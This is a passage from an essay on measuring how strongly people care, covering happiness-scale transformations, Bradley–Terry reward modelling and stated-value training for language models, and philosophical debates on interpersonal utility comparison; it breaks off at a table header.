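Researchers also try to measure intensity with surveys, which seem simpler. Respondents to the US General Social Survey say whether they are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy", and researchers commonly code the answers as equally spaced numbers and average them. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, object that the answers don't show how far apart the categories are or how happiness varies within each.

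When a survey offers three answer categories, researchers can rank two groups by average happiness without further assumptions only under extreme conditions, such as nobody in the happier group giving the lowest answer and nobody in the other group giving the highest. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings and found that none met the conditions. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group. The group with the higher mean then stays ahead under every increasing transformation of the scale if the variances are exactly equal, but some transformation reverses the order if they differ.

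One of the nine findings comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment with families in public housing in very poor areas. It randomly offered some families a rent voucher usable only where the poverty rate was below 10 per cent, while a control group got no voucher. Years later, 26.2 per cent of those who had moved with the voucher were very happy, 56.4 per cent pretty happy and 17.4 per cent not too happy. Among comparable people in the control group, the figures were 24.2, 47.0 and 28.8 per cent.

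Bond and Lang put the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1 and fitted a normal distribution to each group. The voucher group had a mean of 0.60 and the control group 0.44, but the control group was more spread out, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.79. (They label these variances, but the response shares give them as standard deviations.) They then replaced each person's happiness h with e^(ch), which stretches the top of the scale. The mean of a normally distributed group with mean μ and standard deviation σ becomes

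exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

The term in σ² grows faster with c than the term in μ, so a large enough c gives the more spread-out group the higher average. The two groups tie at c = 1.33, and above that the control group is happier on average. At c = 1.33, happiness in both groups is less skewed than American incomes are. As a possible explanation, Bond and Lang suggest that most people gained from moving, but a few had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhood and could not replace what they had there.

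Bond and Lang note that stretching one end of the happiness scale is equivalent to keeping the scale and giving more weight to the people at that end. Someone who claims that the happiest people are far happier than their answers suggest will therefore reach the same ranking as someone who takes the answers at face value but cares more about the happiest. Survey data can't distinguish the first person's claim about feelings from the second person's choice of social welfare function.

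This reversal is less plausible than the method might suggest. The voucher group gave fewer of the lowest answers and more of the highest, so it has the higher average whatever increasing numbers one assigns to the three categories. The result reverses only if the very happy people in the control group were much happier than the very happy people in the voucher group, and nothing in the answers indicates that they were. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) makes the general point that reversals are possible only when a cause has different effects at different levels of happiness. Here, the move would have to help unhappy people and harm the happiest, which could be true but needs evidence.

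Response times might provide some information about the size of differences in feeling. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so response times can help distinguish feelings within the same answer category. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses this to test whether extra income adds less happiness as income rises, an assumption Pigou could not test using purchases.

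### How people use the numbers

A different kind of reply looks at what people do after giving a number. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) uses about 700,000 observations from surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia that question the same people every year. It tests whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicts whether they will move house, separate, change jobs or go to hospital by the next. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, education and marital status. The margins were often tiny. For moving house in Germany, for example, the adjusted R² (roughly, the share of variation that a model explains) was 0.091 for satisfaction and 0.089 for the other variables.

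The chance of leaving a job also fell in a roughly straight line as reported satisfaction rose. This is good evidence that the ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal, because nobody knows how the chance of leaving depends on the underlying feeling. If that relation is curved, the straight line implies that the relation between feeling and rating is curved too.

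Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the spacing more directly with a survey they added in April 2026. They asked 1,127 British and American adults to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each respondent then placed a slider for every answer on a line, so that the distances between them matched how the respondent had understood the scale. The score is the standard deviation of the ten gaps divided by its largest possible value, so equal gaps score 0 and a scale with all its distance in a single gap scores 1. Sliders left in their random starting positions would score about 0.3. The 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks averaged 0.174 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187), after corrections for incomplete effort and for people who said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

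People may space the numbers evenly on a line because they know that numbers are evenly spaced, regardless of how their feelings are spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur partly address this by comparing people's ratings of their own height and weight with the true figures, which again suggests mild curvature. The comparison helps only if people use a satisfaction scale the way they use a height scale.

They also recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. About 60 per cent could change sign under some increasing transformation of the scale, but only about 25 per cent could under a transformation they consider plausible. Precise estimates were much more robust. Of those significant at the 0.1 per cent level, roughly 95 per cent remained significant at the 5 per cent level however they stretched the scale. Bond and Lang are right that the order of two averages can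 depend on the scale, but this is mostly a theoretical problem for strong effects.

Estimates of trade-offs are less secure. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even mild curvature in the scale substantially changes the size of unemployment's effect relative to income's. Bond and Lang found a similar result for national policy. If life satisfaction is assumed to be normally distributed, a one-point rise in the unemployment rate lowers the average as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation, but modestly stretching the top of the scale makes the effects of a one-point rise in each equal.

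A sum of ratings depends on trade-offs of this kind. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe's true satisfaction equals their ratings raised to the power 1.1, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Each 55 becomes about 52 and Chloe's 95 becomes 94.5, so B's total falls to about 198 and A wins. On an 11-point scale, a curve this gentle scores about 0.03 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, a sixth of the average they found. They also found that differences in how individuals use the scale are largely idiosyncratic, so these may partly cancel out in a large population, but a curve that most people share would not.

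## Learning how much people care from their choices

People who face the same two options twice don't always choose the same one, and the Bradley–Terry model uses this inconsistency to measure intensity. If Chloe picks policy C over B only slightly more than half the time, the model implies that she cares little which one she gets. The gaps between a reward model's scores usually come from the same inference.

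### From frequencies to utility differences

Let p be the probability that a person picks x over y, and β her choice precision. Solving the model for the utility difference gives

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p)).

Statisticians call the logarithm the log-odds. If β is 0.05 per rating point, Chloe picks C over B about 56.2 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 0.25, and B over A about 99.1 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 4.75. Someone who doesn't know β can't convert either log-odds into rating points, but can divide the larger by the smaller to get 19, the ratio of her two steps in the table. That ratio places B at 95 on a scale from A at 0 to C at 100. One can also check the model against her choices between C and A. The log-odds of C over A should be 0.25 + 4.75 = 5, so she should pick C 99.3 per cent of the time.

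*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states the general result that if choices follow the model with a known β, the full set of choice probabilities fixes a person's utilities up to an added constant. If β is unknown, the unit is arbitrary too, which leaves an interval scale. This scale need not match the one from Chloe's choices between lotteries, because it depends on how often she wavers, while the lottery scale depends on how much risk she accepts.

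The method works only if Chloe sometimes makes mistakes. If she were perfectly consistent, she would pick C over B every time, whether she rated B at 95 or at 40. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test: data are sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result. Consistent choices between policies fail this test when outcomes are uncertain. Chloe should prefer B to a coin toss between A and C if she rates B at 95, and prefer the coin toss if she rates B at 40, but her choices between the policies themselves would be the same in both cases.

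Each choice reveals little about how much someone cares, even if they choose inconsistently. If Chloe rated B at 90, the point where A and B tie, she would pick C over B 62.2 per cent of the time instead of 56.2. Separating those two figures by two standard errors would take about 270 repeated choices. The other end of the scale is even harder to measure, since she picks A over C only about once in 150 choices. Long before she had made that many choices, she would remember her earlier answers and repeat them.

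### What the model assumes about mistakes

The logistic curve is an assumption, and some such assumption is unavoidable if choices are the only data. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that without one, choice frequencies don't even reveal which option a person prefers. Suppose Ana values x one point more than y on 60 per cent of days and four points less on the rest. She picks x more often, although she values y one point more on average. The Bradley–Terry model would wrongly rank x above y for her, because it assumes that noise is symmetric.

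Response times can reveal this pattern. People usually decide faster when two options are further apart in utility, so Ana should pick y quickly and x slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if a person picks x at least as often as y within every possible time limit, then x's average utility is at least as high as y's. They assume that larger utility differences produce faster choices, but they make no assumption about the shape of the noise.

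The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that β is the same for every pair of options. For a system that answers many kinds of question, this is the more doubtful assumption.

### A typo and a dangerous medical error

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two comparisons that annotators would get right almost every time. In the first, the replies differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. If an annotator picks the better reply in 99 per cent of repeated trials of each comparison, the log-odds are about 4.6 in both cases, and the model assigns the two corrections equal value.

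The frequencies are alike because they depend on how easy it is to see which reply is better, as well as on how much it matters. When two replies differ only by a typo, annotators have nothing else to weigh. The model can also underestimate a difference. If one of two long answers about a medicine gets the dose wrong and few annotators notice, they may split almost evenly, and the model then treats the answers as almost equally good. One could try to repair the model by giving the typo pair a much higher β, but frequencies reveal only β times the utility difference. If β can vary freely from pair to pair, the frequencies no longer show how large any difference is.

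Most preference datasets record only one judgement of each pair, so they don't contain frequencies for individual pairs. Taken alone, a single choice is a frequency of 100 per cent, and the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is infinite. A reward model's gaps are finite because it fits many similar comparisons with the same parameters and because developers limit its training. Its gaps therefore reflect how consistently replies of one kind beat replies of another, whatever the reason.

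### Why comparisons within prompts don't settle trade-offs

A language model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so training that improves some replies can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. To choose which replies to let get worse, an algorithm needs a measure of how much each one matters.

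Their theorem is that no algorithm can always select the best available model using only judgements of which reply to a given prompt is better. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question and the second writes the better birthday poem. Ana cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model, while Ben cares more about the poem and prefers the second. They agree on which answer and which poem are better, so they give identical comparisons, however many are collected. An algorithm that sees only these comparisons must choose the same model for both people, and it will be wrong for one of them. The problem arises even if the system serves a single person, because her comparisons don't show whether she weighs the prompts as Ana or Ben does.

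The proof covers only error-free comparisons within a prompt, so it leaves room for two other kinds of evidence. The first is noise in the comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a person's preferences over models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they determine a reward for each reply, with an arbitrary zero point for each prompt and one unit shared by all prompts. Bradley–Terry frequencies would supply exactly this if β were the same for every prompt, but the typo is a good reason to think it isn't. The second is answers to questions that span prompts, such as which of two corrections matters more.

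### Asking what a better reply is worth

Asking annotators to name a sum of money puts their judgements about different prompts on the same scale. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators for the most they would pay to get the better of two replies instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 judgements on conversations from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Some judgements use the value of a reference improvement as the unit instead of money. One pair, in which the better reply explains common data structures and the worse one reads only "#NAME?", has a value of 6.34. Another pair, two acceptable definitions of "nuclear family", has a value of 0.13. The annotators reported that naming a sum made each judgement about 6 to 10 per cent slower.

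Where standard training uses the logistic penalty, Whitfill and Slocum fit the reward by minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

(r(better reply) − r(worse reply) − w)²,

where w is the stated sum. They adapt DPO in the same way. They also divide each annotator's sums by that annotator's standard deviation, which is already a decision about how to compare people.

In their most direct test, annotators judged replies to three prompts and stated their sums. They then said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed only on those three prompts. Each training method chose a mixture of the two models, and it counted as correct if it gave more weight to the one that the annotator preferred. Training on sums was correct in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3 per cent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 per cent. (They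 add up to more than 100 because either choice counts as correct when the annotator is indifferent.)

This is good evidence that the amounts carry information, though the size of the advantage is less certain. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate effects. The annotators also gave their amounts before judging the models overall, so they may have based those judgments on adding up the amounts.

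In a simulation, they replaced the stated sums with exact score differences from an existing reward model, and the average reward was 50 per cent higher than with DPO. Real annotators are less precise. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the human data, the results were more mixed:

| Measure (per cent) | DPO | Training on stated sums |
|---|---|---|
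| Preferred reply ranked higher | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by stated sum | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, differences of substance only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| The same, differences of style only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the differences into substance and style. DPO did better on style, as one would expect if training on sums gives up minor improvements in favour of important ones. But the table has no error bars, and overall accuracy is barely better than chance. When Whitfill and Slocum changed the strength of the regularisation, the accuracy of training on sums ranged from 34.0 to 65.0 per cent. It never fell below DPO's in those runs, but the variation is far larger than most of the differences in the table.

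The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model describes noise in repeated choices between the same two replies. The model doesn't restrict how utility differences vary from one pair to the next. Their further argument, that the stated sums contradict the model because the sums don't follow a logistic distribution, therefore fails.

### What a stated sum leaves in doubt

Nobody in the study had to pay the sums they named, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and paid sums were not very different. Uniform exaggeration would do no harm, because the unit is arbitrary, but exaggeration that varies between pairs would. For instance, annotators might name large sums for anything that sounds serious because they don't have to pay. The annotator also usually isn't the person who will use the reply. If she would pay $50 to correct a stranger's medical advice, the sum reflects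 how important she thinks the correction is and may be a poor measure of her own welfare.

The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that each dollar is worth the same to a person however many she has already spent. Suppose an annotator imagines a budget of $100 and would pay $80 to correct the medical error and $1 to correct the typo. Under linear utility, the first correction is worth 80 times as much as the second. If her utility is instead the logarithm of what she has left, paying $80 costs her log(100/20), or about 1.61, and paying $1 costs her log(100/99), or about 0.01, so the ratio is about 160. The distortion is small when the sums are small compared with what she has, but the most important corrections are the ones for which she would name large sums. (Whether a dollar measures the same amount of welfare for two different people is a separate problem.)

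### Comparisons, ratings and grades

Developers have avoided numerical judgements because they expect them to be noisy. Rawat gives the usual argument that a person cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. Ratings also need a stable scale, and an annotator may give the same item a 7 in the morning and a 6 in the afternoon. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) add in *The Benefits of Diversity* that ratings cannot distinguish between good items that all receive the top mark. Most of the studies they review favour comparisons. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that judge robots. The best model's judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings when it compared two attempts at a task, and 0.42 when it scored one attempt at a time.

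Comparing two texts takes more effort than rating one, since the annotator has to keep both in mind. Fageot and colleagues therefore combine the formats by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality, so that both kinds of answer can be used to estimate one utility scale. They tested this on simulated answers about 100 items, with total effort fixed. When ratings and comparisons took equal effort and the programme picked items at random, the format made little difference. Mixing the formats did best when comparisons took more effort, accuracy mattered most for the top items, and the programme used early ratings to choose which items to compare. In one such case, with comparisons taking eight times as much effort as ratings, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. However, the simulation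 allowed unlimited independent ratings of the same item, which real people can't provide.

A cheaper compromise is to ask whether the preferred reply is slightly better, better or significantly better. Developers have often decided by hand what these grades mean, for example by requiring larger score gaps for stronger preferences. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades from the data. If s is the difference between two replies' scores, the probability of a grade is

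σ(upper boundary − s) − σ(lower boundary − s).

On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, this reduced errors from 433 with the plain Bradley–Terry model to 282. The results were less clear against other methods that use grades, one of which had the best average in three of six settings.

With grades, an annotator can mark the typo as slight and the medical error as significant. But the number of typos equivalent to the medical error still depends on assuming that noise is logistic and equal for every pair. The top grade also has no upper limit, so it can cover both an unhelpful answer and a lethal one. *GOPO* (2026) instead trains the system on the order of the reward model's scores and ignores their size. This prevents meaningless gaps between scores from affecting training, but it also discards any real information about intensity.

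### Clues that come with the choice

Researchers can also look for signs of intensity in data that accompany a comparison, such as response time. But response time also depends on how fast the annotator reads and how long the texts are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares such signals only within comparable groups, such as the choices of one annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger utility differences. Because it uses only the order of the times, it needs no formula to convert seconds into utility. A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty.

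In simulations where annotators differed in speed, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Response times did poorly on MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because annotators also had to fill in reasons and other details. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking comparisons by how much four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

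Better accuracy at predicting which reply people prefer doesn't show that a method has measured how much they care. If two replies differed only by a typo, or only by a medical error, annotators would almost all choose the correct one, and they might decide quickly in both cases. Like choice frequencies, agreement and speed depend partly on how obvious the better reply is.

Another possibility is that some people choose more reliably than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a scale-heterogeneity model, in which the probability of choosing x over y is

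σ(ρ(c) · (r(x) − r(y))).

Here c stands for an annotator's characteristics, such as age or education, and ρ(c) is the reliability of an annotator with those characteristics. A negative ρ(c) means the annotator tends to pick the worse reply. The data alone can't separate reliability from reward, since doubling every ρ and halving every r leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues solve this by assuming that part of the function ρ is known in advance.

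The model also has to assume that everyone shares the same reward. If one annotator picks x over y 73 per cent of the time and another does so 95 per cent of the time, their log-odds are about 1 and 3. The second annotator may be three times as reliable or may care three times as much, but the model always attributes the difference to reliability. Because ρ depends on the annotator, not the pair, the model also still gives the typo and the medical error equal scores.

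Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as a future way to collect intensities. An annotator could choose between a system that is certain to correct the typo and one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of correcting the medical error. If she is indifferent and satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the medical correction is worth 1,000 times as much to her. This method requires no assumption about the value of money, and the theorem about comparisons within prompts doesn't apply because the choice spans two prompts. But the annotator must reason sensibly about a 1 in 1,000 chance, and people violate the axioms even at the less extreme odds in the Allais choices.

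## Can one person's welfare be compared with another's?

Adding up the ratings for policy B treats a point of Chloe's as worth the same as a point of Ana's. Neither choices between lotteries nor the frequency of repeated choices can show that it is. Suppose we multiply all of Chloe's ratings by a positive number k. If k is 10, she rates A, B and C at 0, 950 and 1,000, and she is still indifferent between B and a 95 per cent chance of C with a 5 per cent chance of A. Her choice frequencies in the Bradley–Terry model also stay the same, provided that her choice precision β is a tenth of what we had supposed. Nothing she chooses would reveal the change, but the totals become

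A: 200, B: 110 + 95k, C: 100k.

A has the highest total if k is below about 0.95, B if k is between 0.95 and 22, and C if k is above 22. The original table is based on the assumption that k is 1. Defending any value of k requires an interpersonal comparison, meaning a judgement that one person's welfare level, gain or loss is larger than another's.

### The sceptical argument

The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons thought that feelings were quantities and that choices could measure them. In *The Theory of Political Economy*, Jevons (1879) compared the will to a pendulum. Economists can estimate feelings by their effect on what people buy, just as physicists measure gravity by its effect on a pendulum's motion. But each person weighs her motives only against her other motives. One mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and nobody could discover this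 if the ratio were the same for every pleasure and pain. This did not trouble Jevons, because his theory of prices did not involve comparing two people's feelings.

Lionel Robbins used this point against welfare economics in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932), where he criticized the argument for redistribution that Pigou had made popular. Robbins accepted diminishing utility as a statement about one person's priorities, but denied that it implied anything about whether a pound is worth more to a poor man than to a rich one.

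He supported this by contrasting two disagreements. If you and I disagree about which of two goods A prefers at certain prices, we can ask A or watch what he buys. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, since each may claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins then imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we could call this hateful but could not refute it, just as we could not prove our own assumption that people are equal.

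One can set the argument out in five steps:

1. Nobody can observe another person's satisfaction directly.
2. A person's choices show only how she weighs options against each other for herself.
3. Speech and bodily signs don't reveal how much satisfaction lies behind them either.
4. So no evidence could settle whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.
5. A claim that no evidence could settle is not a scientific finding, and anyone who makes it is relying on a convention or a value judgement.

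The fact that k can't be observed is a good reason to accept step 2. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* likewise holds that choice behaviour is not enough to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Steps 3 and 5 are more doubtful.

### Meaningless, unknowable or normative

Economists have drawn incompatible conclusions from this argument. Kenneth Arrow wrote that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", which implies that there is no fact about whether Chloe gains more from B than Ana loses. A more modest sceptic would say that there is a fact but nobody can know it. Robbins called such comparisons "essentially normative".

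Jevons's example supports only the modest view. If Chloe could be a thousand times more susceptible than Ana without anyone knowing, then there is a fact about how they differ, even though nobody knows it. Robbins also seems to have thought that such facts exist, since he remarked that in our hearts we do not believe people to be equally capable of satisfaction. As an article on Mises Wire points out, his reply to the economist Roy Harrod, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1938), doesn't dismiss comparisons as meaningless. Robbins described the practical implications of his disagreement with Harrod as "very slender". He was willing to assume equal capacity for satisfaction when judging policies, as long as nobody presented the assumption as science. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, finds other economists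 who agreed that comparisons were normative and used them for policy anyway, and some who counted them as part of scientific economics.

Robbins moved too quickly from "unverifiable" to "normative". Nobody will ever know how many fish were in the sea at noon on the day Caesar died, but a guess at the number isn't a value judgement. A decision to give people equal weight whatever they feel can be normative. Murray Rothbard's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* objects that an "equal capacity for satisfaction" is hard to make sense of. The objection is fair against anyone who thinks comparisons are meaningless, because saying that two capacities are equal is as much a comparison as saying that they differ. A designer who wants to treat Ana and Chloe equally would do better to state that as a principle about weights than to assert that they feel the same.

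A designer should treat k differently under each of these views. If k is unknowable, he can still try to put limits on it and should allow for being wrong. If it is meaningless, no value of k is mistaken, and he needs some other reason for picking one. If it is normative, he has to explain why he should decide it rather than Ana, Ben and Chloe.

### Inference from behaviour and shared biology

People compare one person's welfare with another's all the time without feeling that they are guessing about something unknowable. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) gives the example of a cook who replaces Marmite pâté with chocolate crêpes because one guest finds Marmite revolting and the other, who loves it, will lose only a little. Robbins knew that people make such judgments, but he thought their assumptions were conventions because they varied across times and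 places. That variety is weak evidence, since people have also held many theories about what causes disease, and the causes of disease are not conventions.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if two people behave and react alike in every observable way, we should attribute the same utilities to them in similar situations, because supposing a hidden difference between them is bad scientific method. Human nervous systems also work in much the same way, so a burn probably hurts Ben about as much as it hurts Ana.

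To see how far such evidence could take us, List imagines a much better version of it. A scanner gives a reading whenever a person switches between two options, and the reading always rises with the size of that person's gain. Suppose Chloe's reading for a switch from A to B is higher than Ana's for a switch from B to A. This shows that Chloe gains more from B than Ana loses only if equal readings mean equal gains for both of them. A sceptic can multiply Chloe's utilities by ten, assume that each unit produces a tenth as much signal, and still fit every observation. Comparisons therefore depend on at least one assumption that can't be established from the data.

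List denies that this makes comparisons between people impossible, and draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit!" fits the evidence, but "Undetached rabbit part!" also fits if the rest of the translation is adjusted to match. Translators choose the simpler reading, and we could likewise prefer the simpler hypothesis that people who react alike feel alike. Another way to make the comparison is to pick two conditions, such as severe deprivation and having plenty, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is worth the same to everybody. List acknowledges that this stipulation would be a moral decision.

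The parallel also shows a weakness in Robbins's contrast between the two disagreements. He thought we could find out what A prefers by asking him, but that works only if A means by his words what we would mean by them. A sceptic who accepts this assumption of inner similarity for preferences needs a reason to reject it for their intensity. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and argued that we can't interpret anyone's behaviour without projecting parts of our own minds onto them, so understanding them already gives us a basis for comparison. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) reports Ruth Weintraub's reply that such interpretation makes us assign everyone the same utility scale but doesn't reveal how intense their preferences are.

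Harsanyi's principle is persuasive when people react alike, but it doesn't help much when they react differently. If Chloe complains bitterly about bad service and Ana shrugs, Chloe may be more upset, or she may only express her feelings more freely. Neither hypothesis is obviously simpler. The principle is therefore weakest when k might be far from 1.

People also compare different states of mind within one life. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes a woman who remembers enjoying the piano less as a teenager than she does now. Her tastes have changed, so she is comparing two minds with different preferences. Someone deciding whether to have psychotherapy has to compare possible future selves who would want different things. The woman remembers being a teenager but has no memories of a stranger's life, which limits what the example can prove about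 strangers. Her comparison still makes sense, though, and that is hard to explain if preferences are the only measure and two sets of them can never share a scale. Ng (1997) sensibly argues that economists should rely on choices and preferences where these are sufficient, but should not avoid subjective feelings, or comparisons of them between people, where they are needed.

### Imagining another person's life

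Harsanyi also proposed comparing people's welfare through imagination. An observer considers whether she would rather live as Ana, with Ana's tastes and circumstances, or as Chloe, with Chloe's. The observer's preferences between such positions are called extended preferences. If they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they give a single utility function V(person, option) that covers everybody.

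Suppose the observer must choose between A and B, knowing only that she has an even chance of turning out to be Ana or Chloe. If she is indifferent,

½V(Ana, A) + ½V(Chloe, A) = ½V(Ana, B) + ½V(Chloe, B),

so she regards Chloe's gain from B as exactly equal to Ana's loss. Ana loses 45 points and Chloe gains 95k, which makes k about 0.47. If the observer prefers B, her k is higher. A second question, with an equal chance of being any of the three, would show whether it is above or below 0.95.

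Different observers will get different values of k unless their extended preferences agree. Harsanyi thought these preferences would agree if the observers knew enough. His similarity postulate is that once an observer has allowed for another person's tastes, upbringing and so on, she can assume that this person reacts to life as she would. It extends the principle about similar behaviour to people who differ in known ways. According to Gandjour, Harsanyi defended the postulate as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis available.

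But observers may differ here too, even if they know the same facts. Suppose Ana dreads dependence on other people and imagines Chloe's life under A as miserable, while Ben thinks one would soon get used to it. If Ana's answers imply a k of 1.5 and Ben's imply 0.8, she will choose B and he will choose A. One could combine their extended preferences, but that would require comparing Ana's preferences with Ben's, which is the problem we began with.

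Asking observers to set aside their own attitudes doesn't solve this problem. An observer who has adopted all of Chloe's preferences knows how Chloe ranks the three policies, but may have no basis for ranking being Chloe against being Ana. Harsanyi proposed conversion ratios to put everyone's utilities into a common unit, but Gandjour agrees with critics who say the ratios produce a uniform scale without measuring intensity.

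The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues that an observer born in 1980 cannot imagine being someone born in the first century BC without imagining away who she is. He therefore asks what the observer would want for a person if she cared about that person without reservation. The observer no longer has to imagine a change of identity, but she can put her own view of a good life ahead of Chloe's. Gandjour concludes that Adler's account, like Davidson's, supports only ordinal comparisons between people. Even if that conclusion is too harsh, none of these proposals gives a single k that careful observers would have to accept.

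### Hausman's argument against the preference account

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the fault lies in defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. If welfare is only the extent to which the world matches what a person wants, comparing Ana with Chloe means comparing how high each stands in her own ranking of possible states. An ordinal ranking doesn't show how far a state is from the top or bottom, so it can't be used to compare two people who are both somewhere in between. Cardinal utilities with no upper or lower limit don't help, because there is infinite room above and below everyone. If the utilities do have limits, each person's position is a fraction of the distance from the worst state she has conceived of to the best, with the worst set at 0 and the best at 1 for everybody.

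Hausman thought that anyone who takes the preference account literally is committed to this zero-one rule; he didn't present it as a fair compromise. If neither Chloe nor Ana has any of her preferences satisfied, Chloe can't have less preference satisfaction than Ana. Someone who says that Chloe's worst state is worse than Ana's must therefore be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain.

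Under this rule, a person can become worse off than someone else without any change in her life. Suppose a woman's ranking runs from 0 to 100 and her life is at 80. She then hears of a kind of bliss that she would place at 200. Her life is now only 40 per cent of the way up her ranking, so she has become worse off than a neighbour at 60 per cent. Hausman considered such results ethically unacceptable. Since morality needs acceptable comparisons, he concluded that welfare can't be the satisfaction of preferences.

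In a critical note on *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argues that the paper's case for the zero-one rule fails, and that its demand for acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible accounts of the good. Her second point has some force, since a hedonist can't say how to measure Ana's pleasure against Chloe's, and an objective-list theorist needs weights for health and friendship to judge who is better off. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) asks why two people with very different goals should have to accept the same weights.

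Still, on a hedonist account there is a quantity that Chloe could have more of than Ana, however hard it is to measure, but on the preference account, read as literally as Hausman reads it, there is nothing beyond each person's ranking. If he is right, a developer who collects more comparisons from Chloe will never get closer to k, because the missing information would have to come from what the policies do to her life or how they make her feel, not from her preferences.

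### The utility monster

Even a reliable method of comparison could produce troubling results. Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, beings who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A utilitarian seems bound to sacrifice everybody to them. In the example, Chloe becomes a utility monster when k exceeds 22. At k = 1,000, if the assistant moves from B to C, Ana and Ben lose 110 points between them and Chloe gains 5,000. The assistant would have to give Ana and Ben their worst policy for an improvement that is small on Chloe's own scale.

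If utility were purely ordinal, nobody could be a utility monster, because differences in utility would have no size. But we also couldn't say that a torture victim loses more than his torturer gains, so avoiding monsters is a poor reason to give up comparisons. It seems better to treat the monster as an objection to adding up utilities. Maximin would choose B however large k became, provided that the bottom of Chloe's scale stayed level with Ana's and Ben's. But maximin has a corresponding fault, because if Chloe were badly off and almost nothing helped her, it would take 50 points from each of the others to give her one.

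A utilitarian can also accept the conclusion and doubt our reaction to it. Nobody has met a person who feels a thousand times more than others do, and when we picture one we probably imagine someone greedy. Humans share so much of their biology that differences of that size are unlikely. This makes the monster less of a practical worry for Ana and Ben, but it doesn't answer the objection in principle. Robbins had made the general point that even if economists could prove that a policy increased total satisfaction, that wouldn't settle whether anyone ought to adopt it.

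### What each kind of comparison permits

The sum and maximin require different kinds of comparison between people. Social choice theorists, following Amartya Sen's 1970 work, define each kind by the rescalings that lose no information, much as Stevens did for scales of measurement. A statement is meaningful only if it stays true after every such rescaling. In the table, which follows List's version, uᵢ is person i's utility and every b is positive.

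| What is comparable between people | Rescalings that lose nothing | A statement that survives them |
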